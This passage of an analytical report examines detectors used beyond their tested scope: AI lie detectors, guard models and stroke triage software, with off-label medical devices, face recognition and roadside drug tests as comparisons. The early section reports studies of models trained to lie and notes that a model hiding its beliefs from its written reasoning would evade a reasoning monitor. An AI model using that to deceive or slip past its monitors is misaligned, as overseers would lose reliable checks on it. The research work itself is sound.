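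A prompted model has not been trained on one set of lie types, so it has no familiar types to rely on. But its high score is limited evidence, because GPT-5 decided the final labels by reading the transcripts too, and some of the agreement may come from two language models having the same idea of a lie. A judge of this kind also needs the transcript to contain evidence of the lie, which was missing for the false denials of knowledge in *Liars' Bench*.

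The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared this approach with others. It reports that on prompted lies from 31 open models, all four detectors it tested did better with more capable models. *Did You Lie* reports much weaker results on models trained to lie for detectors that use activations or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing scores 0.5. A judge that read the model's written reasoning still performed well, but the test favored it because the researchers had checked that each model's hidden beliefs appeared in that reasoning. A model that kept those beliefs out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

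A general-purpose reader seems likely to detect an unfamiliar lie better than a detector fine-tuned on familiar ones. A recent competition described in *The Geometry of Lies* also suggests this. It ranked lie detectors on ten held-out datasets, and the winner among those with access to the suspect model's internals scored that model's own judgment of its transcript.

### Guard models and their lists of harms

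A guard model's intended scope is easier to see than a lie detector's because the guard's makers list the harms it should flag. Meta's Llama Guard began with six categories, and a later version used a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that training and testing both used the same list. Good results therefore show that the guard can apply its own list, but not how well it would apply another organization's rules.

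In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) test guards on a wider benchmark, GuardZoo, which combines 32,460 examples from nine datasets under one list of 15 categories. Three language models labeled every example, and human annotators decided the 12,327 on which the models disagreed. As released, Llama Guard 3 8B classified 70.0 percent of cases correctly as safe or unsafe. After fine-tuning on part of GuardZoo, it reached 88.2 percent.

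Much of that improvement probably came from learning a different definition of "unsafe". For instance, GuardZoo includes AI agents acting without permission, such as by deleting a user's emails, which may not violate ordinary content rules. The lower figure is still what an organization would get if it adopted the released guard and assumed it enforced the longer list.

Mo and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned guards on two datasets they had kept out of training, and the guards' F1 scores fell sharply. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are unsafe, so comparing it between datasets is risky. Suppose a guard catches 90 percent of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of safe ones. If 60 percent of the cases are unsafe, its F1 is 89. If only 20 percent are, its F1 is 67, although the guard's error rates are the same.

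The published scores imply that the mix of safe and unsafe cases in GuardZoo changed by about this much. If a guard gets a share *e* of all cases wrong and has an F1 of *F*, written as a fraction, the unsafe cases it correctly flags make up *Fe* / [2(1 − *F*)] of the total. The unsafe share must be between that figure and that figure plus *e*. Applying these limits to all the guards puts the unsafe share between 58 and 63 percent in the familiar data and between 15 and 24 percent in the held-out data. The same method gives a range for how many unsafe cases each guard caught.

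| Fine-tuned guard | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, held-out data | F1, familiar data | F1, held-out data | Unsafe held-out cases caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2 | 84.8 | 90.5 | 66.1 | 62–96% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 88.6 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 65.6 | 64–100% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.2 | 83.1 | 91.4 | 46.4 | 30–47% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0 | 81.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 | 23–35% |

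For Llama Guard, the change in the mix of safe and unsafe cases could explain the whole fall in F1, so it is unclear from the scores whether it missed more unsafe cases than before. The two Qwen guards clearly got worse, each catching more than 90 percent of the unsafe cases in the familiar data but fewer than half in the held-out data. This decline is almost impossible to see in the accuracy figures. The larger Qwen guard was right 81.5 percent of the time, but a guard that never flagged anything would have scored between 76 and 85 percent.

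By the same calculation, the released Llama Guard caught only 55 to 60 percent of the unsafe cases in the familiar data. Its accuracy was 70.0 percent, but flagging every case would have given about 60 percent.

A fairer comparison keeps the test data the same and changes the training data. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small guard on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. The largest model scored an F1 of 87.7 on one dataset after training on other prompts from that dataset, but 79.0 and 67.5 after training on each of the other two. Across the three test sets, training on a different dataset lowered F1 by between 6 and 20 points. Each test set kept the same mix of safe and unsafe cases, so the mix can't explain these drops.

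Performance dropped much less on new topics within one dataset. Islam and Surdeanu removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data and then tested the guard on them. Its F1 stayed at 98.9 for disinformation, slipped from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence. The only large drop was for copyright violations, from 87.3 to 62.2, perhaps because requests to break copyright seldom sound dangerous. These results are good evidence that a guard can learn something more general than a list of topics. But the test was fairly easy, since prompts on the missing topics came from the same collection as the training data and probably resembled it in style.

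Specialized fields are harder for many guards. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on requests that break rules in areas such as finance, law, education and programming, along with similar requests that don't. They used language models to write the requests, drawing on more than 150 policy documents. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 70 percent of the unsafe cases in cybersecurity, with very few false alarms, but only 19 percent in education and 7.5 percent in code generation. In finance it caught 49 percent, but about half of its flags were wrong, which is no better than chance because roughly half the cases were unsafe.

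Other guards did much better in some of these fields. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86 percent of the unsafe finance cases with few false alarms, but only 55 percent of those in code generation. Newer versions of a guard can also perform worse than older ones. Llama Guard 2 caught 60 percent of requests that break the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 25 percent and Llama Guard 4 caught 3 percent. An organization that had tested Llama Guard 2 on its own rules would have needed to test again before upgrading.

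Kang and colleagues also found that guards often missed unsafe cases rather than flagging safe ones. A guard used in the wrong field may therefore show little sign of failing.

### When the task sets the scope

A user's instructions can turn a general-purpose model into a narrow detector. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of scans, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models mentioned the second finding almost every time when asked to report every significant finding. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. None of them mentioned it when told to report only the nodule.

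Shin repeated the test on 24 of the scenarios with three larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the second finding in nearly every narrow report, although GPT-5's result for the ordinary nodule request rests on only nine pairs of valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the second finding in 83 to 96 percent of cases, even when told to report nothing else. Some larger models therefore still make the omission, but not all do.

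When the instruction was to report nothing but the nodule, the models seem to have been doing only what the user asked. Shin replies that people in psychology experiments also miss obvious things because of their instructions, but this shows only that the two cases are alike, not that the model made a mistake. Following instructions is a weaker defense for the ordinary request, because a doctor who asks a colleague for a detailed work-up of a nodule would expect to hear about a collapsed lung. In about 70 to 75 percent of cases, the two GPT-4o models completed the nodule work-up and left out the dangerous finding, so a reader could easily have taken the report for a careful one.

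The breadth of the answer seems to affect whether a model mentions the second finding. When asked a single question about the nodule, the models gave short answers that almost never mentioned it. When asked three questions, they gave longer answers, and Haiku mentioned the second finding 88 percent of the time, but the two OpenAI models still left it out.

A second check caught the missing finding in all 24 of the same scenarios. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the descriptions and GPT-4o mini's narrow reports and asked it to look for critical omissions. In 24 similar scenarios with nothing dangerous to find, it raised three false alerts. Sonnet itself had missed about half of the dangerous findings when asked only about the nodule, so the open question probably helped more than the choice of model. The scenarios were artificial and language models judged the answers, so the rates in a real hospital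 could be quite different.

Testing a detector on held-out failures can show which ones it misses, but only records of actual use can show whether people rely on it to catch those failures.

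## Medical records: how common off-label use is and how patients fare

Medical registries are databases of patients who receive a particular treatment at a group of hospitals, with details of their condition and what happens to them afterwards. Doctors treat these patients as they think best, whereas in a trial researchers decide who gets which treatment. Doctors may legally use a product in ways its label doesn't cover, known as off-label use, so they have little reason to hide it. Registries are therefore good at showing how often doctors use a product off-label, but much worse at showing whether doing so helps or harms patients.

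### How researchers count off-label use

A drug-eluting stent is a small mesh tube that props open a narrowed heart artery and releases a drug that helps keep the artery from narrowing again. The US trials that led to approval excluded high-risk patients, so the first labels covered fairly simple blockages.

Researchers count off-label use by checking each patient's record against criteria drawn from the label. *Clinical outcomes and stent thrombosis following off-label use of drug-eluting stents* (Win, Caldera and colleagues, 2007) listed nine off-label characteristics and put any patient with at least one in the off-label group. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, 59 percent of that group had more than one blockage treated, 54 percent had stents totaling at least 36 millimeters in length, and 26 percent had a blockage where an artery forks.

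The choice of checklist has a large effect on the result, as four registries show.

| Registry | What counted as off-label | Share off-label |
|---|---|---|
| 408,033 US procedures, to the end of 2004 | Any of four common situations | 24.1% |
| 5,541 patients at 140 US hospitals, 2005 | Uses outside the label, plus uses classed as untested | 47% |
| 3,323 patients at 42 US hospitals, 2004–2005 | Any of nine characteristics | 54.7% |
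| 3,082 patients in Germany and Austria, 2013–2016 | Any of 11 criteria, some about technique | 75.2% |

The first row comes from *On- versus off-label use of drug-eluting coronary stents in clinical practice*, which counted four situations as off-label, including a severe type of heart attack. Win and colleagues, whose registry is in the third row, excluded patients treated for that type of heart attack but still found more than twice the share of off-label use, because their checklist was longer. The second row comes from a study co-led by a cardiologist at Northwestern University's Feinberg School of Medicine (2007).

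The last row is for a different product, a scaffold that props the artery open and then dissolves. Huseynov, Behnes and colleagues (2025), in *Absorb® bioresorbable scaffold in “established” versus “off-label” coronary lesions*, counted a procedure as off-label if the cardiologist did not widen the artery with a balloon either before or after placing the scaffold, even if they did the other step. About 30 percent of the off-label group lacked the second widening and 6 percent lacked the first. Without these two criteria, the off-label share would have been between 48 and 75 percent, depending on how many of those patients also met another criterion. Some procedures therefore counted as off-label because of how the cardiologist did them, rather than because they treated an untested kind of patient.

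### Off-label patients compared with on-label patients

In Win and colleagues' registry, 17.5 percent of off-label patients died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure on the same blockage within a year, compared with 8.9 percent of on-label patients. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, off-label patients who had so far avoided these events were about twice as likely as on-label patients to have one at any given point in the year (hazard ratio 2.16). Clots formed in the stents of 1.6 percent of off-label patients and 0.9 percent of on-label patients.

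The Northwestern team found that in the first 30 days, patients with off-label stents were about twice as likely as on-label patients to die, have a heart attack or develop a clot in the stent. For uses the team classed as untested, such as a completely blocked artery, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. After the first 30 days, neither the off-label nor the untested group had a significantly higher risk of these events than on-label patients. But over the year, 7.6 percent of off-label patients and 6.7 percent of untested-use patients needed repeat procedures, compared with 4.4 percent of on-label patients.

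Patient Care Online's *Registries Confirm Worse Outcome When Drug-Eluting Stents Are Used Off-Label* reports that the two teams drew very different conclusions. The Northwestern team found the low overall event rates reassuring, while Win and colleagues stressed that off-label status was the strongest independent predictor of adverse cardiac events. An accompanying editorial suggested that sponsorship might explain part of the disagreement. The studies had different sponsors, and makers of anti-clotting drugs paid for Win and colleagues' work.

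The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Win and colleagues included repeat procedures in their main measure, and the Northwestern team did not. Much of the gap that Win and colleagues found also appeared early. By the end of the first hospital stay, the rate of bad outcomes was 5.9 percentage points higher among off-label patients, and after a year it was 8.6 points higher, on a slightly different measure.

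Neither study shows that off-label use harmed patients, because the off-label patients were sicker to begin with. In Win and colleagues' registry, they were more likely to have heart failure and to have had a previous heart attack or bypass surgery, according to NEJM Clinician. Disease severity is therefore a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

Confounding alone could produce a difference as large as the one Win and colleagues found. Suppose patients with simple disease have a 5 percent chance of a bad outcome and patients with complex disease have a 20 percent chance, whether the use is on-label or off-label. If 80 percent of the off-label group and 20 percent of the on-label group have complex disease, 17 percent of the off-label group and 8 percent of the on-label group will have a bad outcome.

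Statistical adjustment can account for heart failure, because some patients in both groups have it. It can do much less about differences in the blockages themselves. If a label excludes blockages at a fork in an artery, every patient who has one is off-label, so there are no on-label patients with the same problem for comparison.

Another way to allow for severity is to compare actual outcomes with predicted ones. The study of 408,033 procedures used a risk model to predict how many patients in each of four off-label situations would have a bad outcome in hospital. The actual rates were lower than predicted in all four. This is somewhat reassuring about the short term, but a model can only allow for the factors it includes, and cardiologists may have chosen the new stents for patients who looked likely to do well.

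### Comparing treatments in similar patients

When a patient has a blockage where an artery branches, the useful comparison for the cardiologist is between the treatments available for that kind of patient, rather than between that patient and others with simpler blockages.

Marroquin and colleagues (2008) made such a comparison in patients who had received stents off-label, comparing drug-eluting stents with older bare-metal ones, which release no drug. Doctors had used stents off-label in 48.7 percent of patients with drug-eluting stents and 54.7 percent of those with bare-metal stents. After a year, the adjusted risk of death or heart attack did not differ significantly between the two off-label groups, and patients with drug-eluting stents needed fewer repeat procedures. Roy, Buch and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of off label utilization of drug eluting stents*, reached a similar conclusion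 by comparing 546 patients who had drug-eluting stents off-label with matched patients who had bare-metal ones.

These findings are compatible with those of Win and colleagues, because off-label patients can do worse than on-label patients whichever stent they get and still do better with a drug-eluting stent than with a bare-metal one. Win and colleagues warned doctors not to assume that the advantage of drug-eluting stents in trials would extend to untested, higher-risk patients. The warning was sensible in 2007, but their data couldn't show whether the advantage extended to such patients, because every patient they analyzed had a drug-eluting stent.

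Doctors chose which stent each patient got, so some confounding may remain in the comparison of the two stents. The comparison also can't show whether some of these patients would have done better with bypass surgery or medication alone.

The same distinction applies to the detector tests described earlier. Many of them measure how much worse a detector performs on unfamiliar failures than on familiar ones. A developer deciding whether to use the detector on unfamiliar failures also needs to know how well the alternatives detect them.

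A comparison of on-label and off-label patients can be misleading on its own, as the dissolving scaffold shows. Huseynov and colleagues found that 1.08 percent of off-label patients had a confirmed clot in the scaffold within 30 days, compared with 0.26 percent of on-label patients. The on-label figure represents only about two people, and when the researchers added probable clots, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also did not adjust for the off-label patients' more severe disease. After five years the rates were almost identical, at 2.74 percent off-label and 2.66 percent on-label.

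The gap between off-label and on-label patients had closed by five years partly because the on-label patients were doing badly too. The scaffold had been off the market since 2017 because it did worse than metal stents. Huseynov and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of more than 3,000 patients in which 2.5 percent of those with the scaffold developed clots over the long term, compared with 0.8 percent of those with metal drug-eluting stents.

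For some heart valves, the label reflects a real difference in design. In aortic regurgitation, the aortic valve leaks and lets blood flow back into the heart. Doctors can insert a replacement through a catheter, but most of these replacements were designed for narrowed valves, where hard calcium deposits help hold the new valve in place. A leaking valve usually lacks these deposits, so two products approved for regurgitation have clasps that grip the patient's own valve instead.

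*Comparative outcomes of on-label and off-label transcatheter aortic valve replacement* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 studies of 2,682 patients with leaking valves. Doctors placed the replacement valve successfully in 97 percent of patients with on-label products, 92 percent with off-label balloon-expandable valves and 85 percent with off-label self-expanding valves. The off-label self-expanding valves moved out of position in 10 percent of patients, and 15 percent of patients needed a second valve. Both rates were 2 percent for the on-label products.

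All of these patients had the same disease, so this comparison is less exposed to confounding by severity than the early stent studies were. It is still weaker evidence than a trial, because most of the studies were retrospective and hospitals used different products. When Peng and colleagues compared the products in pairs and corrected for multiple comparisons, the differences in the need for a second valve remained significant, but the differences in placement success did not. Thirty days after the procedure, 3 percent of on-label patients and 7 percent of off-label patients had died. After a year, the figures were 6 and 10 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

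An off-label use can also do well on one measure and badly on another. *Safety and efficacy analysis of the off-label use of pipeline embolization devices* covers a mesh tube that doctors use to treat aneurysms, or bulges, in the brain's arteries. The researchers matched off-label patients with on-label ones. At follow-up, the aneurysm had closed in 78 percent of the off-label patients and 74 percent of the on-label patients, but the artery had narrowed inside the tube in 21 percent of the off-label patients and only 4.9 percent of the on-label patients. A registry that recorded only whether the aneurysm had closed would not have shown the difference in narrowing.

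### Prescription drugs

To measure off-label drug use, researchers usually compare the patient's diagnosis with the uses on the approved label. Radley and colleagues did this for 160 common drugs in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), using a US survey from 2001. About 21 percent of uses were off-label, and 73 percent of those had little or no scientific support, so poorly supported off-label use made up about 15 percent of all use of these drugs. The off-label rate varied widely by drug and was highest for gabapentin, an anticonvulsant, at 83 percent.

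*Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) gives newer figures, based on about 1.6 million US prescriptions between 2016 and 2021. Its main estimate is that 25 percent were off-label. This estimate treats a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the drug was approved, even if the doctor prescribed it for something else. The figure rises to 44 percent under a stricter rule that considers only the condition linked to the prescription. The looser rule probably misses some off-label use, but the stricter one may overcount it because the survey relied on households to report the patients' conditions.

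Such differences in method make it hard to say whether off-label prescribing has become more common. Blankart and Lichtenberg list earlier estimates of 11 percent in Quebec and, in the United States, 30 percent in 1993 rising to 38 percent in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* gives a range of 12 to 38 percent for prescriptions from US doctors' offices and calls such estimates "hardly precise."

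Off-label use is most common where there are few approved treatments or where manufacturers have not tested their drugs on the patients being treated. More than half of cancer drug use is off-label, according to the Congressional Research Service. Doctors treating children often have to choose between a drug tested only on adults and no drug. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization*, combined 45 studies of children in hospital and found that 56 percent of prescriptions were off-label or for unlicensed drugs.

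Users can follow one limit in a scope statement while ignoring another, as when a doctor prescribes a drug for an approved use but the patient has a condition that makes it too risky. Blankart and Lichtenberg also checked for these conditions, called contraindications, and found one in 56 percent of on-label prescriptions and 49 percent of off-label ones. These figures probably overstate how much prescribing was dangerous, because they count any match between a patient's conditions and a long list of contraindications.

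Estimates of how much off-label use lacks good evidence also vary with the setting and who judges the evidence. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reviews hospital studies with much lower figures than Radley and colleagues' 73 percent. In one dermatology clinic, 19 percent of off-label use lacked sufficient evidence, and in one gynecology department, 12 percent of off-label cancer drug use had only weak evidence. Single departments may not be typical, and the studies may not have required the same standard of evidence.

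The best data on whether this evidence affects how patients fare come from Quebec. Eguale and colleagues, in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), followed 46,021 adults who started 151,305 prescriptions. Doctors could enter the reason for each prescription and what happened to the patient in their electronic record system. The researchers counted adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months, where one person-month is one patient taking a drug for one month.

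On-label use led to 12.5 events per 10,000 person-months, and off-label use to 19.7. The extra risk was concentrated in off-label uses without strong scientific evidence, which had an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.54 compared with on-label use. Off-label uses with strong evidence had a ratio of 1.10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.88 to 1.38), which was not significantly different from 1, though these uses could still be somewhat riskier than on-label use. The difference between the two off-label groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

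Confounding is a concern here as well. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* quotes an outside expert, Dreischulte, who thinks off-label patients are likely to be more vulnerable, which may be why the original trials excluded them. Their vulnerability could account for much of the overall difference in adverse events between on-label and off-label use. It less easily explains the difference between better-supported and poorly supported off-label uses, since both groups of patients fall outside the label. Confounding could explain that difference only if the patients with poorly supported uses were more vulnerable, or if their drugs were riskier for everyone.

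Eguale and colleagues measured side effects, so their results don't show whether the drugs worked. If a drug does nothing for a patient's condition, even the ordinary risk of side effects is too high.

Doctors have sometimes been wrong about off-label uses that seemed well founded. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) describes two examples. Doctors prescribed hormone therapy, approved for symptoms of menopause, to prevent heart disease because observational studies suggested it would. A randomized trial then found that it increased heart disease and breast cancer. Doctors also gave low-dose aspirin to older people without heart disease because its effect on clotting made a benefit plausible. A trial found that it increased major bleeding and had no net benefit.

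For other uses, nobody has run a trial large enough to settle whether the drug works. Trazodone is an antidepressant that US doctors mostly prescribe for insomnia, and at least 85 percent of its prescriptions in 2019 were off-label. A guideline from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against using it for insomnia, but two systematic reviews concluded that it works. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that Americans spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia in 2019, roughly ten times the cost of a typical approval trial. The drug is generic, so its makers have little to gain from paying for a trial.

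### How far the comparison with detectors goes

Given the medical figures, people will probably use AI safety detectors out of scope fairly often. Doctors are trained and have an official label to consult, which users of a deception probe lack, and they still prescribe beyond it in a large share of cases. The Quebec results also suggest that "out of scope" is too broad a category for predicting harm. Later work will provide good evidence for some uses beyond a detector's original tests, and those uses deserve more trust than ones that merely seem similar to the tested ones.

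The outcome figures apply less well to detectors, because a stent is a treatment rather than a test. A user may take the absence of a warning from a detector as proof that a model's output has no problems at all, while no cardiologist takes a working stent in one artery as proof that the others are clear. When a stent fails, the patient often has symptoms and returns to the hospital, where the registry can record the failure. A problem that a detector misses usually leaves no such record. The doubled risk in the early stent studies therefore can't be used to estimate how much harm might come from using a detector out of scope.

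A registry for detectors would also be harder to build. A stent patient's record shows which artery the cardiologist treated, so a researcher can check years later whether the device's label covered that use. A detector's log lists the cases it flagged, but not which failures the user assumed the other cases didn't have. Researchers would have to ask users what they had relied on the detector to find, then search the unflagged cases for what it had missed.

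## Detectors in everyday use: stroke software, face recognition, drug tests, car warnings and AI-text detectors

Some misuse of detectors becomes public even without registries, because regulators publish warnings, people sue after wrongful arrests, and researchers ask car owners what they think their cars can do. The main danger with stroke software and blind-spot warnings is that someone takes the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. With face recognition, roadside drug tests and AI-text detectors, the main danger is that someone treats an alert as proof. People made these mistakes even though written warnings against them were common.

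### Stroke software

The FDA authorized the first stroke triage tool, ContaCT, in February 2018. Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a copy of the FDA's decision, describes a test on 300 scans, half of which showed a blockage in a large artery. The software flagged 87.8 percent of the scans with a blockage and correctly left 89.6 percent of those without one unflagged. Its scope statement ruled out using it in place of a full patient evaluation or relying on it to make or confirm a diagnosis, but did not specify which arteries the software covered.

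The FDA's reasoning depended on clinicians following that advice. If the software missed a blockage, it would send no notification, and radiologists would find the blockage when they read the scan as usual, leaving the patient no worse off than without the software. But in 44 cases that the software flagged correctly, it notified a specialist after about 7 minutes on average, compared with 59 minutes through the usual process. A stroke team that urgently needs to decide what to do may therefore notice that there has been no alert long before it hears from a radiologist.

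The FDA's letter of April 2022 suggests that some teams did misuse the software. The FDA said that information from real-world use indicated that health care providers might not know what the software was for. It warned that the software cannot rule out a blockage and that its makers may not have designed or tested it for every artery in the brain. Because the letter gives no count of misuse and mentions only the potential for injury or death, not any injured patient, it is good evidence that the FDA saw a problem but doesn't show how large the problem was.

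The American College of Radiology, a professional body, says the misuse could happen because the makers' phone apps often send results straight to the clinicians making the decisions, with little or no warning that the results are only for triage. Those clinicians may mistake an alert for a diagnosis and act before a radiologist has checked the scan, especially where no expert is available to read it immediately. The concern is plausible, though radiologists have an interest in being consulted.

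Time pressure probably adds to the problem. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal describes tracing tiny branching vessels from slice to slice while the patient may be losing brain cells every minute. The task is particularly hard on a smartphone in a brightly lit room. Bansal suggests that any overreliance may come from people trying to do the right thing very quickly.

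In July 2023 the FDA added a new study to its letter but left its recommendations unchanged. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage* (Kunst et al., 2023) tested two products, each at a different hospital, on consecutive emergency stroke scans. The table shows the share of blockages each product found, depending on which arteries the researchers counted.

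| Arteries counted | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's own test | 97% | 87.8% |
| Internal carotid and M1, the first part of the brain's middle artery | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| The same, plus the M2 branches | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| All the arteries studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |

When the researchers counted only blockages in the internal carotid and M1, the software at hospital B did slightly better than its maker had reported, but the software at hospital A fell well short of its maker's reported results. Both products missed about four in ten blockages when the researchers counted all the arteries.

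These figures also show that blockages in other arteries were common. To lower the overall figures this much, they must have made up about 30 percent of all blockages at hospital A and 35 percent at hospital B if the software found none of them, and more if it found some. The real detection rates may also be lower than those in the table, because Kunst et al. used the original radiology reports as their standard. A blockage that both the radiologist and the software missed would not appear in the figures.

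A missing alert can also mean that the software never analyzed the scan. The software produced no result for 79 of the 704 cases at hospital A and 20 of the 642 at hospital B. Unless it clearly reports such failures, a clinician who receives no alert can't tell whether the scan is clean, the software missed a blockage or it produced no result.

Some products make many errors even when used within their scope. *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke* reports an independent test of another product, e-CTA. Its overall accuracy was 72 percent, rising only to 76 percent when the researchers excluded blockages in arteries the software did not assess and scans with thicker slices than recommended. Used as intended, the software would still miss about a quarter of the blockages it was supposed to find.

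After the FDA's letter, makers changed their labels. The maker of Rapid LVO filed new wording within weeks. Innolitics' *Rapid LVO* reproduces the old and new statements. The old one said that the software flagged suspected large vessel occlusions, and the new one specified the internal carotid and M1. The software had always covered only those arteries, so anyone who relied on the old statement could easily have expected it to flag occlusions in others.

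ContaCT, by then called Viz LVO, followed in October 2022. Its new label specified the end of the internal carotid and M1, and the phone app began to display the software's limitations. According to Innolitics' *Viz LVO ContaCT*, the maker's testing confirmed that the app displayed them as expected. The filing included no performance data, so it doesn't show whether clinicians noticed the limitations or acted differently because of them.

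Some makers have also widened what their software can find. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* reproduces the label of an Aidoc product that the FDA cleared in May 2026. The label lists 12 stretches of artery, including M2 and the basilar artery at the back of the brain, so users are right to expect the product to cover M2. But in a test on a newly added type of scan, it missed nearly one in five blockages.

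Clinicians may not discover such misses from experience. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage tools, from review before sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the petitioner had argued that radiologists readily notice changes that make such software less safe or effective. The FDA replied that a patient's true condition may not be known until a wrong result has already led to a misdiagnosis.

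### Police face recognition

Face recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect, such as a still from a video, with a database of mugshots or driver's license photos, then lists possible matches. It can find people who look like the suspect, but it can't show that any of them committed the crime, and the real culprit may not be in the database.

Police policies usually acknowledge that a face recognition match is only a lead. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more," as quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) states that the process alone does not justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. The Orlando police policy, which Right on Crime reproduces, says officers may use a result only as an investigative lead and must make their own identification.

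Even so, the ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests caused by police relying on face recognition. Police held one of those arrested, Kimberlee Williams, far from home for a crime she had nothing to do with. When prosecutors dropped the last charges, the authorities released her in mid-December with no phone or money. She lost her job, and five years later she was still trying to recover.

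According to a letter from the ACLU (2026) to the police department, a Maryland detective sought Williams's arrest on a lead from a corporate investigator. The ACLU argues that visually comparing the suspect's picture with the software's match is never enough to support an arrest. A lead passed between organizations may also lose any warning about the software's limits, so that the detective sees only a name and two similar faces.

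Police in the UK have made the same kind of mistake. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Gould (2026) describes officers who reviewed a match and apparently noticed only that Choudhury and the man in the picture were both of Asian appearance, despite clear differences between them. Police held Choudhury for almost ten hours and released him after the officers who came to interview him saw that he was not the man in the picture. This suggests that a careful look at the start would have prevented the arrest, though Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and is presenting one side of the case.

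Even a careful human check of a face recognition match can fail, because the software picks people who look like the suspect. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool a witness. A database of five million people would contain about 50 of them, and good software would be very likely to find some. If police put one of those people in a photo lineup, the witness may pick that person for the same reason the software did. The identification then adds much less evidence than it seems to. Confirmation would have to come from evidence other than the face, such as a phone record placing the person near the crime.

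The Orlando case that Right on Crime describes followed this pattern. Officers used face recognition to find a decades-old mugshot of a man named Burgess and put him in a photo lineup, where a hotel employee identified him. The officers had looked for evidence beyond the match, as the policy requires, but the employee's identification depended on the same resemblance. The state attorney eventually dropped the case.

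In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. They held her for 11 hours, and she was cleared a month later. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, the police chief said the face recognition software had worked as designed and blamed the lead detective's handling of a photo lineup. Both could be true, since software that finds lookalikes can work as intended and still lead police to show a witness an innocent person's photo.

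Records of wrongful arrests show that the standard warning fails to prevent some of them. The ACLU of Minnesota concludes from such records that the warning does not work. But the records can't show how many mistakes the warning prevents, because they leave out cases in which an officer heeded it and dropped a weak lead.

Detroit went beyond a warning and restricted how its police use face recognition. They have used it since 2017, and at least three people have sued the city over misidentification, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. A settlement in 2024 led to new policies and procedures. Police may search only in cases of suspected violent crime or home invasion, and they may never make an arrest based on a match alone. In 2025 they made nine searches, only one of which produced a lead. Biometric Update attributes the decline in searches to tighter policies and notes that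 all the requests concerned Black males. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, even if officers are no more careful with the matches they get.

### Roadside drug tests

A roadside drug test is a small pouch of chemicals that change color when they react with a suspected drug. Police call the result presumptive, meaning provisional until a laboratory confirms it. Other substances can cause the same color change. SAN's *This field drug test confused bird poop for cocaine* lists food, medications and bird droppings among the causes of false positives.

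According to *False Positive*, by the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke Law School, the makers of drug tests state on the packaging that a laboratory must confirm any result. The center also describes how the courts can bypass that step. Many people arrested after a positive test can't afford bail. Prosecutors offer to let them plead guilty and go home; otherwise they stay in jail until the laboratory has tested the substance. An innocent person may reasonably plead guilty, and is then convicted on a result that no laboratory has confirmed.

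Every official in this process may know that the result is provisional, so reminding them would change little. The defendant bears the burden of waiting for the laboratory and so has a strong reason to give up the one check that could establish innocence. This is a form of substitution that doesn't require anyone to decide that the roadside test is accurate enough to replace the laboratory.

These tests are used in about 773,000 US drug arrests a year, according to *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* (2023), a report from the Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania based on a national survey of police agencies. The University of Pennsylvania's summary calls them one of the largest known contributors to wrongful arrests and convictions, and possibly the largest. The Quattrone Center estimates that they falsely implicate about 30,000 people a year, according to the Reason Foundation's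 *Colorado becomes the first state to address wrongful arrests and convictions*.

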